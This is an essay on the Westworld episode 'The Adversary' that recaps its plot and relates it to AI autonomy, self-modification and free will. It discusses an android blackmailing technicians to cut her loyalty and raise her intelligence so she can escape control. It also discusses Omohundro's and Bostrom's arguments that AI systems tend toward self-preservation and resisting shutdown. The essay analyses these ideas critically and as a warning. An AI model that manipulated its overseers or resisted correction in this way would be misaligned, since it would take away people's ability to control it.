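# "The Adversary" (Westworld, season 1, episode 6) and AI autonomy

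## What happens in the episode

"The Adversary" is the sixth episode of *Westworld*, an HBO science-fiction series about a theme park where androids play the characters. The episode first aired on 6 November 2016. Its main story follows Maeve Millay, an android played by Thandiwe Newton (who then went by Thandie). Maeve learns that engineers wrote her personality and that it consists of adjustable numbers. She pressures two human technicians into changing some of them, ending with the one for her intelligence.

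That scene is the main reason the episode comes up in discussions of AI autonomy. A machine is autonomous in a weak sense if it acts from its own internal program, and in a strong sense only if it is the author of the goals it acts on. Maeve has the weak kind of autonomy, but the episode leaves it unclear whether she has the strong kind. Her upgrade is also a fictional case of self-modification, in which a system changes its own program, abilities or goals, directly or by getting others to do it. Some viewers connect the upgrade with theories of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. SpoilerTV's reviewer took the whole series to be about "how AI can become dangerous", with Maeve as the key to it.

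### The park and its hosts

The park, also named Westworld, belongs to a company called Delos. Its androids, the hosts, look and feel like people and populate a Wild West setting for paying human visitors, the guests. Guests may befriend the hosts, sleep with them or shoot them, but the hosts' programming forbids them to seriously harm a guest. Each host repeats a storyline, its loop, until the staff reassign it. When a host dies, as SF Encyclopedia explains, technicians in laboratories deep underground rebuild it and edit its memory so that it can resume its role "as for the first time". A host may play several characters over the years. The staff call each version a build, and a host should remember only its present one. If the staff forget to wipe a memory, a safety feature makes the host take it for a dream, according to the fan-run Westworld Wiki.

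In her current role, Maeve is the madam of the Mariposa, a saloon and brothel in the town of Sweetwater. By the start of "The Adversary", she no longer forgets as hosts are supposed to. Robert Ford, the park's co-founder and director, has given the hosts an update called the reveries, gestures that draw on traces of earlier memories, and Maeve has been getting flashes of a farmhouse, a daughter and an attack. In the second episode, she wakes on the operating table while two technicians, Felix Lutz and Sylvester, are treating an infection in her abdomen. She holds them off with a scalpel and runs into an area full of damaged hosts. Back in the park, she sketches the suited figure she half remembers, goes to hide the sketch under a floorboard, and finds a stack of identical sketches already there. Then she gets an outlaw to dig a bullet fragment out of her stomach, which convinces her that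 she is not mad. At the end of the fifth episode, she is awake in the laboratory again, with a robotic bird that Felix has been repairing perched on her finger.

### "I was born. You were made."

"The Adversary" opens with Maeve walking to work past a street gunfight that no longer interests her. She picks out a rough-looking guest, takes him upstairs and insults him until he turns violent. She wants him to kill her because dying is the quickest way to reach the repair rooms. Refinery29's *Westworld Episode 6 Recap* (2016) notes that when he is too slow, she puts his hands on her throat herself. She wakes in front of a horrified Felix and says, "Now then. Where were we?"

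Felix explains to Maeve, fairly gently, that she does everything because somebody upstairs programmed her to, and that he is human, like the guests. When she asks how he knows, he can only answer, "I know. I was born. You were made." She takes his hand and points out that they feel the same. He replies that the difference is in the head. He tells her that her processing power goes well beyond a human's, but that she is under "our control – well, their control". Culturess' *Westworld Recap* (2016) emphasizes that slip. Felix also takes orders from Delos, risks his job by talking to her, and cannot afford to visit the park he helps to run.

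Maeve does not believe that anyone controls her, so Felix pairs a programming tablet with her and shows her the screen as proof. It displays her dialogue tree, a branching map of words and phrases that light up as she speaks them. When she tries to say something that is not on the screen, she stammers and freezes.

Reviewers described this display in two ways. Trammell's recap, *Westworld*, described a scripted list from which the program chooses Maeve's words. PopMatters' *Maeve Ascends as More ‘Westworld’ Secrets are Revealed in “The Adversary”* described software that predicts her every word and shows possible variations beside it. The second description fits better with Felix's statement, recorded by Showbiz Junkies, that the engineers designed her completely but she can improvise just a little. On either account, the tablet shows that a program generates Maeve's speech, but not that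 a human writer composed each sentence beforehand.

### The tour and the advertisement

Felix, panicking, restarts Maeve, who first asks to see "upstairs". He knows it is a terrible idea but takes her anyway, dressed to pass for staff. They begin where workers are hosing down the bodies of dead hosts. On the floors above, machines pump blood into white, unfinished bodies, and colour spreads through the skin. Artificial buffalo, deer and horses learn to walk. Technicians watch hosts rehearse quarrels and kisses, and on the design floor a sculptor shapes a face. Maeve says almost nothing during the tour, which is set to a string arrangement of Radiohead's "Motion Picture Soundtrack".

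On the way back she passes a big screen showing an advertisement for the park with the slogan "Live Without Limits". In it she sees herself in a field with the daughter from her dreams.

Downstairs, Maeve asks Felix, "How did you have my dreams?" He explains that hosts are given different builds, and that her dreams are memories of a former role. The girl belonged to that storyline. Maeve protests that she has run the Mariposa for ten years, but Felix tells her it has been far less. Some recaps give the time as about a year, while The Mary Sue's *Westworld‘s “The Adversary” Brings Us More Maeve, More Daddy Issues* gives it as a year and a half. The other years are backstory. The staff reuse hosts in this way because a core personality takes "thousands of hours to build", as Logos Con Carne's *Westworld* notes report Felix saying.

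### Blackmail

Sylvester walks in, sees a host wearing a dress, assumes that Felix is acting out a fantasy and threatens to report him to Quality Assurance, the department that polices the hosts. Maeve stops pretending to be switched off and puts a scalpel to his throat. He insists that she cannot hurt him, or anyone. She replies that her makers built her to read people and that she knows what he wants. Sylvester gives way, so the scene leaves open whether she could have hurt him. Refinery29 took the scene as a sign that Felix's tinkering had already damaged Maeve's core directives, the rules that stop hosts harming people. That is possible, but she does not injure a human in this episode.

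Maeve's stronger leverage is what she knows about Sylvester. The technicians can switch hosts on and wipe their memories afterwards, and she says it took her "all of five minutes to understand why". Sylvester has been renting out hosts to the many lonely young men down there. As a madam, she would normally expect a share, but she offers to give it up in exchange for some alterations to herself.

Several reviewers did not believe this would work. Refinery29 asked why the two men did not just put her to sleep and erase her memory again. SlashFilm's *Westworld Episode 6 Spoiler Review* argued that their fear for their jobs "doesn't hold water", since their offences look minor next to a dangerously malfunctioning host that they ought to report. The objection is fair for Sylvester, but Felix's behaviour is easier to believe because he has been curious about Maeve from the start and seems to like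 her.

### The settings

The two men show her the attribute matrix, a chart of her personality on the tablet. It covers twenty traits, including charm, candor, courage, loyalty, humility and tenacity, each scored from 1 to 20 according to the Westworld Wiki. Collider picked out two of Maeve's starting values, cruelty at 1 and empathy at 9. The middling empathy score is odd for a host whose job is to read customers.

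The label "bulk apperception" puzzles Maeve, and Felix explains that it means overall intelligence. Apperception is an old term from philosophy and psychology for making sense of new experience through past experience. Maeve's score is 14, the highest the park allows any host, because she manages other hosts and the company wants her to be smart, but, as she says, "not too smart."

She starts with loyalty and pain, and has Felix turn both down. The recaps word the pain change differently, but all mean that she will feel less. Trammell writes that her "pain levels" go down, Ryan writes in *‘Westworld’ Recap and Reaction* that her "ability to feel pain" is reduced, and other summaries describe a higher tolerance for pain. How much less she will feel is uncertain. TV Insider's *‘Westworld’: 4 Burning Questions From ‘The Adversary’* says the setting is as low as it will go, while the others mention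 only a reduction. Pain is not one of the twenty traits on the chart, so the Westworld Wiki supposes that it is in a second group of settings.

Felix notices that someone has already changed Maeve's settings. The Mary Sue lists the altered traits as paranoia and self-preservation, while Ryan lists paranoia and "survival instincts" and writes that both were raised by someone with "much higher restriction levels" than Felix. According to Collider, the changes do not appear in the log. In the second episode, by contrast, staff adjusted Maeve openly. They doubled her aggression because she was failing to win over guests, and Elsie Hughes, a programmer, then reset her perception and emotional acuity.

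Sylvester wants to stop at once. Maeve persuades him with the advice she gives new girls at the brothel, roughly that if someone is going to exploit them either way, they should choose the option that pays. She then has Felix raise her bulk apperception to the maximum, which he does without arguing. She shivers, sighs and smiles, and says, "Dear boys, we're going to have some fun, aren't we?"

| Setting | Change | Who changed it | Figures |
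|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Down | Felix, for Maeve | No figure |
| Sensitivity to pain | Down | Felix, for Maeve | No figure; "as low as possible" in TV Insider |
| Bulk apperception | Up | Felix, for Maeve | From 14 to 20 |
| Paranoia | Up | Unknown person, earlier | No figure |
| Self-preservation | Up | Unknown person, earlier | No figure |

It is hard to know what a score of 20 means without a human score for comparison, and reviewers' guesses differed widely. Collider put Maeve far above any human being, while Den of Geek's *Westworld Episode 6 Review* put her at about the level of a rocket scientist. SpoilerTV's reviewer wondered whether she needed the extra six points, since she had grasped each new fact about her world within moments. She had indeed done all her persuading, threatening and blackmailing with a score of 14.

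The hidden alteration is the bigger puzzle, and the episode doesn't establish who raised Maeve's paranoia and drive to survive, or why. Those changes might well lead a host to distrust the park, but they don't show that someone with high-level access had "orchestrated Maeve's budding awareness", as Doux Reviews' *Westworld* (2016) concluded. TV Insider asked only whether the changes had given her a push, which is about as much as this episode supports. The season finale adds a disclosure about her later escape.

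### The other hosts

Other hosts besides Maeve are slipping out of the staff's control. Elsie and her superior, Bernard Lowe, are investigating who has been smuggling data out of the park through a transmitter hidden in a host's arm. Elsie follows the signal to an abandoned theatre and finds a relay for the "bicameral" system, a disused way of sending commands to older hosts, which hear them as voices. The records implicate Theresa Cullen, the head of Quality Assurance, in the smuggling. They also show that someone else has been reprogramming old hosts for weeks, down to their prime directives, so that they may be able to lie to people and hurt them. The login belongs to Arnold, Ford's former partner, who has been dead for decades. Before Elsie can bring the data back, an unseen attacker grabs her. Meanwhile, Ford visits an unregistered host family that he keeps, which is modelled on his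 own childhood and obeys only his voice, and finds its dog dead. The boy, a copy of the young Ford, says that the dog ran after a rabbit and that he later found it dead. When Ford switches him into analysis mode, a state for questioning hosts, the boy admits that he killed it. Arnold's voice had told him that the dog was a killer by nature and that "if it was dead, it couldn't hurt anything anymore".

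### Production and reception

Halley Gross and Jonathan Nolan, one of the series' creators, wrote the episode, and Frederick E.O. Toye directed it. About 1.64 million American households watched the first broadcast, and 1.07 million viewers saw it in Britain on Sky Atlantic. Of the 28 reviews that Rotten Tomatoes collected, 89 per cent were positive. Critics praised Newton most, and the tour almost as much; SlashFilm thought it might be the strongest sequence in the series so far. The A.V. Club's *Maeve goes through the looking glass on a strong Westworld* gave the episode an A-, though its critic had grown uneasy about how long Newton spends naked, while accepting that the nudity shows who has power over whom. Most complaints were about other parts of the episode. Den of Geek took off a star for the scenes with Lee Sizemore, the park's drunken head of narrative, and Entertainment Fuse's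 *Westworld* review called the episode uneven apart from Maeve.

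## The episode as a warning about machines that escape control

Several reviewers saw the settings scene as a safety failure. Baranowski (2016), in *Westworld Episode 6*, wrote that the technicians failed "Stopping Killer Robots 101" when they gave in to Maeve and raised her intelligence. Frame Rated's reviewer considered her the biggest antagonist to the safe running of the park. SpoilerTV's reviewer thought the upgrade endangered both guests and managers, since the staff could now only hope she wouldn't tell the other hosts what she knew.

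FilmBook's *TV Review* noted that neither technician seemed shaken by an earlier moment, when Maeve puts the scalpel to Sylvester's throat. Their indifference is strange whether or not she could have cut him, because a host who may be able to hurt people has just threatened one of them, and they still go on to make her more intelligent.

Swapna Krishna's essay for Reactor, written after the first season, interprets the hosts using *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how machines might surpass humans and what they might do then. Chess computers can beat every living person but can do nothing else, so what matters is general intelligence, which carries over from one task to another. According to Krishna, Bostrom thinks the hardest part of building it is getting a machine to understand ordinary language. The hosts can do that, and they adapt to new situations,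 so Krishna concludes that they probably have human-level intelligence already and that their programming restrains them. Bostrom expects superintelligence to follow soon after human-level intelligence. If Maeve ever became superintelligent, Krishna writes, it would go badly for the humans who had terrorized her.

### The theory

The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make,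 provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Bostrom's book quotes.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has reason to rewrite itself, because better algorithms would improve all its future games. It also has reason to protect its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess, and to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play at all once unplugged. According to Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, the programmer never built any self-protection into the robot.

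Bostrom (2012) developed the same idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that self-preservation, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources help an agent achieve almost any goal. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and noted that people have good reason to file their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

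### How well Maeve fits

Much of the episode fits this theory well. Omohundro expects a system to study itself in detail before changing anything, because a careless edit could spoil everything it does afterwards. Maeve likewise asks questions, takes the tour and looks at her traits before the first change. Omohundro also doubts that keeping a system away from its own code would stop it from improving itself. A sufficiently intelligent system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building proxy agents to do what it can't do itself. Maeve can't edit her own settings, so she gets Felix to do it.

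The episode is most convincing as a warning when Maeve gets her changes by manipulating people rather than by breaking into a computer or forcing a door. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom, notes that he lists social manipulation alongside hacking among the "superpowers" that would speed up a machine's rise. PopMatters describes the technicians as Maeve's "brood of psychological hostages". FilmBook adds that she manipulates Felix with the tools her programming gave her, although he has access to that programming and knows what is in it. The security of the park's cap on intelligence depends on the technicians who hold the tablet, and one of them has a secret that could get him fired.

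Maeve begins the episode by arranging her own killing, which is consistent with Bostrom's argument that an agent able to switch bodies needs to preserve its goals but need not care much about any particular body. Death only sends her to the repair room, whereas a memory wipe would erase everything she has learned and any plans she has made. Her hold over the two men helps to prevent a wipe.

Maeve's decision to lower her loyalty is harder to explain with this theory, which implies that an agent should normally resist changes to its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. If serving the park was one of her final goals, she should have left her loyalty alone. Lowering it makes sense if loyalty was only a restraint that kept her from getting what she wanted. This seems more likely, since she shows little loyalty anywhere in the episode, but she never says what her final goal is.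 Frame Rated's reviewer also wondered what her grand plan might be.

The hidden changes to her settings are a bigger problem for this reading. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself although nobody programmed it to, whereas somebody turned up Maeve's self-preservation and paranoia by hand. Gizmodo Australia argued that this was how she came to notice the flaws in her world and decided to act, and asked whether her achievement was really a victory. If that is right, her escape from control began with a person tampering with her. Tampering is a real danger, but Omohundro was warning that a harmless-looking goal can lead to harmful behaviour without it.

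Maeve's motives don't fit well either. The Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, dismissed the idea of robots resenting their low status as "the stuff of science fiction". It thought indifference was a more plausible danger than malice, because humans need scarce resources that an AI might use for something else. Maeve has much to resent, and she is not indifferent to the people around her.

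Some critics reject the theory altogether. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the range of options its programmers defined. A chess program therefore can't pursue its goal by resisting someone who tries to unplug it, because that isn't a move in chess. By the same reasoning, a host built for Sweetwater should have no goals involving the floors above it. This argument fits the chess program better than it fits Maeve. Her makers built her to read people and win them over, and she can use those skills on the technicians.

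### One increase or an explosion

What the episode doesn't show is Good's explosion. Bostrom's book has a simple formula for the speed at which a system's intelligence grows, which Benthall sets out:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does some of the work itself, *O* rises as *I* rises. Benthall writes this as *O* = α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β is everyone else's. When *R* stays constant, growth is exponential. But improvements may get harder to find once the system has made the easy ones. If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate instead of exploding.

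Maeve's scores can illustrate the difference if we pretend that each point on the chart stands for the same amount of intelligence. Felix raises her score from 14 to 20, a gain of six points, or about 43 per cent. The table compares that single increase with two ways it might have continued.

| Round | One increase to a fixed maximum | Six points every round | 43 per cent every round |
|---|---|---|---|
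| Start | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 29 |
| 3 | 20 | 32 | 41 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 74 | 496 |

The episode shows only one round, after which the three columns are identical. Still, the fixed maximum best describes what happens on screen. The scale stops at 20, and Maeve persuades others to make the changes but does none of the engineering herself. An intelligence explosion would require her to use her new intelligence to get past 20 or to redesign herself, and the episode ends before she tries either.

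Benthall doubts that a machine could get very far by rewriting its software alone. He concentrates on prediction, which he regards as an important part of intelligence. A system can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data, and new data must come from the outside world. Benthall admits that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. Still, it describes Maeve's position rather well. As far as the episode shows, her hardware is the same after the upgrade, and information from Felix, the tablet and the tour has helped her most.

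### Smarter, freer or less loyal

Reviewers wrote mostly about the intelligence setting, but the change to Maeve's loyalty may matter more. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, could go with almost any final goal. The tablet similarly has separate numbers for ability and disposition. Bulk apperception is an ability, while loyalty is a disposition because it affects what Maeve does with her abilities. Her sensitivity to pain is also a disposition, in so far as pain deters her. A brilliant and loyal host might be very useful to Delos, but a disloyal one with a bulk apperception of 14 has already blackmailed an employee. Maeve also has her loyalty lowered before her intelligence is raised, so she has already lost some of the docility that Good made a condition when she becomes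 more intelligent.

The episode gives no human score for comparison, so how intelligent Maeve becomes is guesswork. FilmBook described her as smarter than every human in Westworld, possibly including Ford, partly because people use only 6 per cent of their brains, a version of a popular myth. Den of Geek put her far beyond Felix, which is easier to believe because she had outwitted him before the upgrade. Felix's remark about her superior processing power doesn't settle the matter, because he makes it while her score is still 14, and fast processing is not the same as good judgement. The episode doesn't show a superintelligence either, since Maeve clearly excels only at handling people.

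Krishna, by contrast, concludes that Maeve may not have been thinking for herself, because the season finale reveals that somebody had scripted her rebellion. In Krishna's view, Maeve reaches "actual human-level intelligence" only when she gets off the train out of the park and goes back for her daughter.

This confuses intelligence with free choice. Leaving the train may show that Maeve can choose her own goal, but it requires no more planning or insight than blackmailing Sylvester did. That view also seems inconsistent with Krishna's earlier argument that the hosts' command of language probably puts them at human level already. The distinction matters for the warning because the chess robot in Omohundro's example is dangerous without any freedom to choose its goal. Maeve could be just as hard to control if she had been following a script throughout.

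### Fearing Maeve and cheering for her

Many viewers of "The Adversary" didn't side with the humans, though warnings about dangerous machines are usually written so that the audience will. Collider called the ending "how the robot apocalypse begins" and thought people might deserve it. A commenter at Doux Reviews said that a robot uprising, horrifying in the 1973 film on which the series is based, would here "practically be divine justice". Baranowski called Maeve "obviously someone to cheer for" but also thought she was about to become very frightening.

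One possible explanation is that viewers respond separately to her autonomy and her apparent capacity to suffer. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested how these two traits affect people's reactions in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. After three pilot studies with 374 people, they ran four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary AI assistant named Corion. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze came in, and decided to give up its calculations and read about wind. The sentient Corion, which could sense and feel, took intense pleasure in the breeze. Other participants read about a Corion that lacked the trait being tested. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and answered questions about Corion and about AI in general.

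| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Belief that AI is harmful | Support for bans on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher with autonomy | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Higher with sentience | Higher with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | Both, in four combinations | Higher with autonomy only | Lower with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | As in 3, but without the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels | Higher with autonomy only | No clear effect |

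Autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful every time. In the first experiment, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, where participants weren't told whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read about a sentient AI may find it threatening because they assume it is also autonomous. Sentience had a much larger effect on whether people thought Corion had a mind, raising their ratings by about 45 points out of 100, compared with 28 for autonomy.

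These results partly fit the split over Maeve, who comes across as both autonomous and able to suffer. But the questions about harm and moral treatment concerned AIs in general, and participants read only half a page about an office assistant, while viewers have watched Thandiwe Newton play Maeve over six hours. Autonomy, like sentience, made participants more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, and in the largest experiment its effect was nearly as large. Maeve's independence may therefore be part of why viewers cheer for her, as well as why they worry.

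## Whether Maeve chooses or follows a program

The season finale, "The Bicameral Mind", aired on 4 December 2016, four weeks after "The Adversary". By then Felix, the outlaw Hector and his companion Armistice are helping Maeve escape. In cold storage, where the park keeps its retired hosts, they find Bernard, who has turned out to be a host himself. Felix repairs him, and Maeve asks him to remove her memories of her daughter. According to Fetchland, Bernard says he can't remove them without destroying a critical part of her structure. She then asks who altered her code.

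Bernard finds that somebody has given Maeve a new storyline called "Escape", which Showbiz Junkies reports includes recruiting her helpers. The code on his screen also lists manipulation and a later stage, which SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Showrunners Reveal Which Host First Used Free Will* calls "Mainland Infiltration". Maeve refuses to believe him. "These are my decisions," she says. "No one else's!" She then carries on with the escape.

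Hector and Armistice stay behind to hold off the guards. Felix hands Maeve a note with her daughter's location, and she boards the train out of the park alone. She watches a mother and young girl sitting near her, then gets off just before the station loses power and goes back to look for her own daughter.

TheWrap's *Untangling the Many Complex Plot Threads in the ‘Westworld’ Season Finale* explains that somebody changed Maeve's code well before she met Felix. The changes carry Arnold's name, but Ford indicates later in the finale that he was using it. In the second season, according to Winter Is Coming's *Westworld season 2, Episode 9 recap* (2018), Ford confirms to Maeve that he wrote the code that was supposed to put her on the train.

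### The settings scene in hindsight

On a first viewing, "The Adversary" seems to show Maeve discovering that people control her and taking the controls away from them. Viewers who have seen the finale know that she may only be carrying out an early stage of Ford's story. She needs the technicians to escape, and blackmailing them fits a storyline that includes recruitment and manipulation. Ford was probably also behind the hidden increases in her paranoia and self-preservation.

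Even the cut to Maeve's loyalty, which seemed to be her clearest act of rebellion, suited Ford, who was by then preparing a revolt against Delos. The change may have made her harder for the staff to control, but no harder for Ford.

Ford can't have written every step, though. Felix and Sylvester are human, and Ford had no way of knowing that Felix would agree to the tour or that Sylvester would walk in when he did. Uproxx's *Want To Know The Answer To Maeve’s ‘Westworld’ Decision Before 2018?* raises the possibility that Felix was working for Ford, but the finale doesn't establish it. Without an accomplice, the storyline could work only if it gave Maeve a goal and left her to find the means. She would then have chosen the blackmail much as a chess program chooses its moves, in pursuit of a goal someone else had set.

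### The case that she isn't free

Before the finale aired, Paul Levinson asked in *Review of Westworld 1.6* whether an android's behaviour is programmed if a programmer makes it behave in an unprogrammed way. He compared this to the "be spontaneous" paradox, in which someone who acts spontaneously on request may only be complying, and someone who refuses may be the spontaneous one.

Distinguishing two meanings of "unprogrammed" makes the paradox less puzzling. Behaviour can be unprogrammed because no program causes it, or because the programmer didn't decide what it would be. Maeve's threats to Sylvester could easily be unprogrammed in the second sense, but not in the first, since everything she does runs on code. This answers Levinson's question, though the answer will disappoint anybody who hoped that Maeve had got outside her program.

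Charles Rubin, writing in The New Atlantis just after the finale, was more interested in the revolt. Stories about artificial creatures often treat rebellion as proof that they have minds like ours. Rubin traces a respectable version of this idea to the philosopher Hegel, who held that a slave wins recognition as the master's equal by freely risking death. The hosts don't fit Hegel's account well, because technicians can rebuild them and they may be risking nothing. And since Ford wrote the revolt for his own purposes, the hosts didn't choose it and weren't defying their programmer, so it can't show that they have human-like freedom.

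That seems right, but it removes only one piece of evidence, and Maeve might still be free in some other respect. Rubin wonders whether a maternal instinct or an act of self-sacrifice would be a better sign of humanity than killing, but concedes that a sceptic could attribute those to programming too. He also doubts that the human guests do much better, since they pay to repeat the same few pleasures.

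The screenwriter Stephen Beckner thinks Maeve is following a program even when she leaves the train. In Skeptic's *Out of the Loop, Lost in the Maze*, he argues that she wants two incompatible things and that one psychological effect outweighs the other. "Change the code, change the outcome," he writes. The settings scene supports his view, since Felix can alter what motivates Maeve by changing a number.

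But drugs, head injuries and poor sleep can also change what people decide, and few conclude that nobody ever decides anything. Beckner accepts the comparison and uses it to question human freedom, asking whether any human creates all the fears and hopes that drive them. His argument therefore gives no reason to think Maeve is less free than the man holding the tablet. Whether it counts against the freedom of both depends on whether freedom requires a choice without prior causes.

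### Desires about desires

Compatibilists say that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided that those causes work through the agent in the right way. An essay on IAI, adapted from *Westworld and Philosophy* (2018), applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version of this view to "Maeve's dilemma".

Frankfurt distinguishes between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or for something to happen, such as to rest, to eat or to punch a friend. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as wishing to be rid of the urge to punch him. A being that follows its first-order desires without caring which of them it acts on is a "wanton". A person wants some desires to lead to action and others not to. For Frankfurt, people act freely when they act on a motive they identify with and nobody is coercing them.

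IAI's examples of wantons are Hector and Armistice. Maeve has altered their scripts to make them help her, and they fight to the end without asking about the risks or showing any wish to escape themselves. On this account, Maeve becomes a person when she weighs leaving against finding her daughter and chooses the one that fits who she wants to be.

If that is the test, though, Maeve could have passed it in "The Adversary". Her request that Felix reduce her loyalty looks like a literal second-order desire, a wish to have less of a certain motive. She can act on that wish by having him move a slider, which is a more direct method than most humans have.

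The train is a less tidy example than the essay suggests. Shortly before boarding, Maeve asks Bernard to delete her memories of her daughter, so she apparently wants to be free of the attachment, yet she then acts on it. Perhaps she has changed her mind and now embraces it, or perhaps it was too strong for her, as with an addict who wants to stop and takes the drug anyway. IAI allows that motherly feelings might have overtaken her. The example fits Frankfurt's theory only if the first explanation is right, and the close-up of Thandiwe Newton's face doesn't quite rule out the second.

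### A law to herself

In *A Place to Be Free*, Joshua Crabill starts from the Greek roots of "autonomy", which mean "self" and "law". An animal following its instincts has only weak autonomy, and so does a host following its code. Crabill calls strong autonomy self-determination. He compares the hosts to the player piano in Maeve's saloon, whose keys move by themselves but only because somebody chose the songs. When Maeve plans her escape, the goal is inside her, but she didn't choose it.

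Crabill answers this with an argument from Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant. Korsgaard holds that a reflective mind can step back from an impulse, such as the impulse to run, and must then decide whether to treat it as a reason to act. Even if someone else can predict the result, Korsgaard writes, "I must still decide what to do." Crabill adopts her conclusion that determinism does not threaten freedom.

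This describes part of Maeve's position. Knowing that a program produces her next thought doesn't tell her what the thought will be, and she still has to work out what to say to Sylvester. But if having to decide is enough for freedom, she seems to have been free throughout the escape, since she had to make decisions the whole time. Crabill says that she lacked self-determination until Bernard told her the truth.

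A similar problem affects his account of self-editing. By the eighth episode, "Trace Decay", Maeve has administrative privileges over her own code and that of other hosts. Crabill thinks that she is free once she can give herself orders as well as take them, and that she can now write her own story far more than most humans can. Yet two episodes later she is still following the "Escape" storyline, which she could have deleted if she had known it was there.

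### The tablet as an argument

Refinery29 took Felix to be telling Maeve in "The Adversary" that she has no free will. His proof is the tablet that she fails to outwit. He seems to reason that because the screen shows her words as they come, a program must produce them, so she can't be choosing them.

A simple case helps to show how much this proves. Suppose that a speaker knows at least two words, and that a display shows one of them, *w*, before she speaks. Let *f*(*w*) be the word she says after reading it. The display is correct only if

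$$f(w) = w$$

If she may say any word except the one displayed, then *f*(*w*) differs from *w* for every word she knows, and no display can be correct, however much information the computer has about her. The table compares her with two other speakers. All three know only "rain", "river" and "road", and the contrary speaker always says the next word on the list, returning to "rain" after "road".

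| Word on the display | Contrary speaker says | Speaker with a fixed answer says | Obedient speaker says |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | river | river | rain |
| river | road | river | river |
| road | rain | river | road |
| **Correct displays** | None | "river" | All three |

The contrary speaker would be easy to program. Anyone who knows its rule and sees the display can predict its next word every time, as long as they don't show it the prediction. So a speaker can contradict every prediction it reads and still be completely determined.

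Donald MacKay made the same point in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, using breakfast as an example. Suppose a super-observer who knows the full state of your brain writes down whether you will choose porridge or prunes. Once you read the note, your brain is no longer in the state he studied. If he tries to allow for the note's effect, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. For the reader, the prediction becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act". By contrast, reading about a sneeze won't stop it once it is far enough along. MacKay, who credits the basic idea to a 1950 article by Karl Popper, thought this difference separated voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

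The regress ends if hearing the forecast doesn't change the choice. A man who will have porridge whatever anybody tells him can read a forecast of his breakfast and it will still be correct, as with the speaker whose answer is fixed. MacKay would presumably still call the man's choice voluntary, because he could have had something else.

MacKay didn't claim that any of this disproves determinism. If the brain is a determinate system, an observer who doesn't reveal the prediction could be right every time. MacKay also thought that a random break in the causal chain would make a choice less rational and therefore less the chooser's own. Takács draws a much bolder conclusion from the same paradox, that determinism contradicts itself. The contrary speaker is a problem for that view because it is fully determined and involves no contradiction. It is also a problem for MacKay if the ability to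 defy a displayed prediction is supposed to be enough for freedom, since a three-word program can do that and nobody would hold it responsible for anything.

So beating the tablet wouldn't have shown that Maeve was free, and her failure to beat it may not show that she isn't. The failure does seem to count against her by MacKay's standard, since anyone can defy a forecast that they will eat porridge. But the tablet seems to be doing something easier than forecasting. It displays the process that produces her words as it runs. Each alternative she tries comes from the same program, so it would appear on the screen too. A human who tried to outrun a fast enough readout of their own brain would presumably also fail, though they would probably give up rather than freeze as Maeve does.

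The last step in Felix's argument is weak. A program produces Maeve's speech, but that rules out her choosing her words only if the program is something other than her. If the program is her mind, the screen shows her choosing. The screen can't show whether somebody else gave her the aims behind her choices, and that kind of outside control turned out to be the real threat to her independence.

### Installed motives

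Changing one's own settings doesn't give autonomy if the wish to change them is part of somebody else's plan. A phone that installs its own updates modifies itself, but that doesn't make it autonomous. The ability to change the installed goal, which for Maeve is escape, would count for more. "The Adversary" doesn't test whether she can do this, because every change she asks for in the episode makes escaping easier. In the finale, Bernard tells her about the goal, and she denies that it came from anyone else.

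On the other hand, it would be unreasonable to demand that Maeve choose all her motives. She would need an earlier motive to choose the first one, and humans don't choose their first motives either. The more reasonable worry is that Ford gave her these drives so that she would board a particular train, whereas human drives evolved without any such aim. A person whose desires someone else has arranged for his own purposes is under that person's control in a way that someone with an ordinary upbringing isn't.

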